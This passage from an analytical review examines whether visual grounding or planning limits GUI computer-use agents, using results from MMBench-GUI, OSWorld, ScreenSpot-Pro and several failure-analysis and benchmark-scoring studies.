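Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison of models in their MMBench-GUI paper. The table gives success rates on single-application tasks under two step limits, and on multi-application tasks under a 50-step limit.

| Agent | Grounding score | One application, 15 steps | One application, 50 steps | Several applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 2.87 | 7.14% | 9.35% | 3.68% |
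| GPT-4o with UGround-V1-7B | 65.68 | 19.36% | 25.07% | 4.31% |
| GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.32 | 20.90% | 26.60% | 8.78% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 64.32 | 20.18% | 23.02% | 6.00% |

Adding UI-TARS-1.5-7B as the grounder raised GPT-4o's success on single-application tasks from 9.35% to 26.60%, a factor of 2.8. Replacing UI-TARS's own planning with GPT-4o's raised success only from 23.02% to 26.60%, a factor of 1.15. Wang and colleagues conclude that visual grounding is the main bottleneck and that better reasoning adds little once an agent can see well enough.

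The two ratios can't support that conclusion, because each comes from one pair of systems and the two swaps differ greatly in size. One swap replaced a grounder that scored near zero with a good one, while the other replaced a mediocre planner with one that may not be much better. The planner swap would have given the larger ratio if it had started from a very poor planner. Its measured gain of 3.58 points is also within the margin of error of about 4.5 points.

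Part of the 2.8 may come from fixing a coordinate fault, since a grounder that returns correctly scaled positions would correct a misread coordinate frame as well as inaccurate clicks. GPT-4o's Android results give some reason to suspect this. It completed 25 of the 116 tasks by itself, although it hit only about 2% of the Android targets in the grounding test. Either it relied heavily on actions that need no precise click, or it clicked more accurately during tasks than its grounding score suggests.

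UGround and UI-TARS-1.5-7B have nearly the same grounding score, but on tasks that span several applications, GPT-4o completed about 11 tasks with UGround and 22 with UI-TARS. The 6.00% success rate for UI-TARS alone is too low for a fair comparison because it counts 47 unattempted web tasks as failures. Excluding web tasks, UI-TARS completed about 7.4% of tasks alone and 9.9% with GPT-4o as its planner.

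In the text of their paper, Wang and colleagues mistakenly give GPT-4o's success rate as 6.13%, rising to 17.50% with a grounder. Those figures are scores on their efficiency measure, which gives more credit to tasks completed in fewer steps. The paper's tables give the correct success rates, which are 9.35% without a grounder and 25.07% with UGround. Their CVPR supplement repeats the error.

OSWorld results from other agents show how unstable such ratios are. Yutori's copy of the official results includes OpenAI's o3 alone and with Jedi-7B as its grounder, at three step limits:

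| Step limit | o3 alone | o3 with Jedi-7B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9.1% | 42.4% | 4.7 |
| 50 | 17.2% | 50.6% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 23.0% | 51.0% | 2.2 |

The ratio between the same two models' success rates ranges from 2.2 to 4.7, depending on how long the agent may keep trying. The gain is steadier, at 28 to 33 points. Adding a grounder clearly helped o3 a great deal, though the software around the two agents may also have differed.

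Once an agent has a decent grounder, changing the planner can affect task success more than changing the grounder. With GTA1 as its grounder instead of Jedi-7B, o3 scored 2 points lower at 50 steps and 2 points higher at 100. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 as GTA1's planner raised success from 53.1% to 63.4%. Both GTA1 agents could also act by writing code, so GPT-5 may have gained partly by writing better code. Still, these results differ from those in MMBench-GUI, where changing the grounder mattered more.

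Shi and colleagues compared their BiGrounder-4B with other grounders, using GPT-4o as the planner and the same interaction limit for each. BiGrounder had the highest success rate on both of their task benchmarks, though Shi and colleagues call the gains "modest but consistent". Modest gains are about what one would expect when every grounder in the comparison already works fairly well.

### Scores in 2026

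The best general-purpose models now do both jobs themselves, much better than the systems in those experiments did. The ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld 2.0 scores below come from OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The OSWorld-Verified scores come from Yutori's list, which runs to 7 August 2026.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro, no tools | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
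| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | no result | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% | 86.0% | no result |
| Claude Opus 5 | no result | 83.4% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | no result | 65.7% |

R&D World (2026) lists the developers' own OSWorld-Verified scores, including 85.0% for Fable 5, a point below its official result. The highest official score is 90.2%, for an agent that can also write code.

The leading agents have passed the human success rate on the original OSWorld, which *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) gives as 72.36%. OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours each and an agent about 318 tool calls. At launch, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned a partial score of 54.8%, so the partial scores in the table shouldn't be read as shares of completed tasks. OpenAI also used only the tasks that work without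 internet access.

These figures give a rough idea of how often errors now go uncorrected. An OSWorld task takes roughly 30 actions, so a success rate of 86% implies that about 99.5% of actions either work or get corrected. If Fable 5 missed as often as it does on ScreenSpot-Pro and never recovered, it would complete about 2% of such tasks. Either most OSWorld targets are easier than those in ScreenSpot-Pro or the model recovers from most of its misses, and probably both are true. The same calculation for the 20.6% success rate on OSWorld 2.0 also implies that about 99.5% of calls either work or get corrected.

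From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the miss rate on ScreenSpot-Pro fell by two thirds, from 23.1% to 7.3%, while the points lost on OSWorld 2.0 fell by only a fifth, from 34.3 to 27.4. OpenAI changed much more than grounding between the two models, so better grounding may explain little of even this smaller improvement.

### Do grounding scores still predict success?

Element location and task success scores still rise together across models of very different strength. The table adds three specialist models to the earlier comparison of PointerBench with OSWorld-Verified, all at 100 steps, and leaves out the models whose coordinates were probably misread.

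| Model | PointerBench | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.2% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.1% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | 72.1% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.9% | 34.8% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 47.3% | 26.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 40.6% | 27.4% |

The models rank in almost the same order in both columns. But the three Claude models are newer, presumably much larger, and better at planning, so the table can't show how much of their success comes from locating elements.

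Among models of similar strength, grounding scores predict little about task success. OpenCUA-7B scores 78.1 on grounding in MMBench-GUI, UI-TARS-72B-DPO scores 74.3, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B scores 64.3. With a limit of 50 steps, they complete 28.2%, 25.8% and 27.3% of OSWorld tasks, respectively. The grounding scores span about 14 points, but the success rates span less than 3, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B completes more tasks than UI-TARS-72B-DPO despite its lower grounding score.

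Task success can also change a lot while grounding ability stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the OSWorld tasks within 15 steps, 58.1% within 50 and 62.9% within 100. UI-TARS-72B-DPO gained only 3 points from the same extra steps. Sonnet may have used the extra steps to recover from errors or to finish longer tasks, which its grounding score doesn't measure.

Scores on some grounding tests are also nearing the maximum. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* lists MMBench-GUI grounding scores of 92.6% for its 27-billion-parameter model and 87.9% for the 4-billion-parameter version. Because models of such different sizes score so closely, the test can't explain large differences in task success between good agents.

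OSWorld has another weakness as a measure of element location, because an agent may not need to point at anything. *WeaveBench* (2026) used the same model to run two agents, one that worked only from the command line and couldn't see the screen, and one that used screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They passed about the same share of the OSWorld tasks, but the command-line agent took 14.3 steps on average and the other took 29.0. A language model judged both sets of runs, so the pass rates aren't comparable with official scores. But if an agent that never clicks fails about as often as one that does, missed clicks probably don't cause most OSWorld failures.

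### What goes wrong in failed runs

Choi and colleagues looked for causes in the failed runs of GPT-5.4-mini, a fairly weak agent that completed 18.3% of 316 OSWorld tasks. A language model read each run and labeled it with one or more of four kinds of failure:

- The agent misunderstood the goal or the next step, or stopped too early.
- It misread the screen, for example by believing that a closed menu was open.
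- It didn't find an operation that becomes visible only after another action, such as a command inside a menu.
- It aimed at the right element and missed.

The last label applied only when the agent's written reasoning named the correct target. This avoids much of the ambiguity in judging a click only by where it lands.

Choi and colleagues found that the most common kind of failure differed by benchmark. It was hidden operations on OSWorld (67.1% of failures), missed targets on WebForge's web tasks (70.0%) and misread screens on AgentNetBench (45.1%), which scores single actions on recorded screenshots. Their explanation is that desktop programs keep many commands in menus, while web pages show most controls openly but pack small ones close together. Hidden operations accounted for only 8.0% of failures on WebForge.

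Their own figures don't support the description of OSWorld. Misunderstanding (82.6%) and misread screens (73.1%) were both more common than hidden operations, and missed targets were the least common problem, at 27.5%. The four shares add up to 250%, so a typical failed run had two or three kinds of problem, and fixing the clicks would have made far fewer than 27.5% of the failed runs succeed. The same applies to WebForge, where the agent completed only one of 50 tasks.

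Choi and colleagues then gave the agent images from earlier runs as a memory. They tried full screenshots and, in their own method, small crops around the relevant element, chosen to fit the current part of the task. The OSWorld results were:

| Memory | Tasks completed | Misunderstood task | Misread screen | Hidden operation | Missed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
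| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| Selected crops | 27.2% | 67.1% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

With full screenshots as memory, the share of all tasks that failed with a missed target rose from about 22% to 29%, yet success rose by 2 points. That gain is only about seven tasks, but it shows that success can improve even when the agent locates elements less accurately. With the selected crops as memory, success rose by 9 points, and the largest improvement was in reading the screen. On WebForge, where missed targets were most common, neither kind of memory raised success above 2.0%.

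### Failures that aren't the agent's

A recorded failure may also be a scoring error. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and judged 15.3% of these verdicts wrong. In 16 runs the agent had done the task but the checking program rejected its result, and in 7 the task was impossible or broken. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

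For OSWorld, 17.5% of the failure verdicts were wrong. If that share holds for Claude Fable 5, wrong verdicts account for about 2.5 of the 14 points it missed. The true number could be higher, because better agents still fail broken tasks, which then make up a larger share of their failures. Dong and colleagues didn't review recorded successes, so runs wrongly marked as successes may offset some of these points.

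They then looked for the earliest decisive error in each of the 122 genuine failures:

| Cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and feedback | 48 | 39.3% |
| Planning | 43 | 35.2% |
| Clicking the wrong place or control | 9 | 7.4% |
| Other errors in execution | 8 | 6.6% |
| Other or unclear | 14 | 11.5% |

Dong and colleagues' 7.4% for wrong clicks is much lower than the 27.5% that Choi and colleagues found on OSWorld. The figures are compatible because Choi and colleagues counted every kind of problem in a run, while Dong and colleagues counted only the first one that caused the run to fail. The agents and the mix of benchmarks also differed.

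The most common single error was repeating an action that had no effect, which happened in 36 runs. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. Some of these runs may have begun with a missed click, since clicking on empty background also changes nothing. The two language models that labeled the runs agreed only moderately on causes (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact share of failures due to each cause is uncertain. Even if wrong clicks had started twice as many of the failures, they would still account for far fewer than planning and feedback.

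### Noticing what a click did

An agent can recover from a miss only if it notices that the screen didn't change as it should have. MMBench-GUI's content and grounding items don't test this because each uses a single screenshot.

Desktop-Delta Bench contains 2,013 items made from recordings of office work on Linux. In 463 of them, a model sees three shuffled screenshots and must put them in order. In 105 of those 463, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model must reject it without being told that it might be there. The best of eight models got 65.1% of the ordering items without a stray screenshot completely right, and 65.7% of those with one. Models often repeated the order in which the screenshots were shown.

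In the other 1,550 items, a model sees the screen just before and just after one action and must work out what the action was and where it happened. The best score for recognizing clicks was 0.96, where 1 means no false alarms and no missed actions, but the best score for drags was 0.76. When models did recognize a drag, they generally located it well, so identifying the action was harder than locating it for drags.

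The test is in some ways harder than an agent's usual situation, because an agent knows which action it just took and only has to check the result, while the three screenshots to be ordered can be minutes apart. But the weakness is consistent with the runs in which agents kept repeating a click that did nothing. If models get better at noticing when a click has done nothing, *r* in the formula for recovery will rise, and each further point of grounding accuracy will add less to task success.
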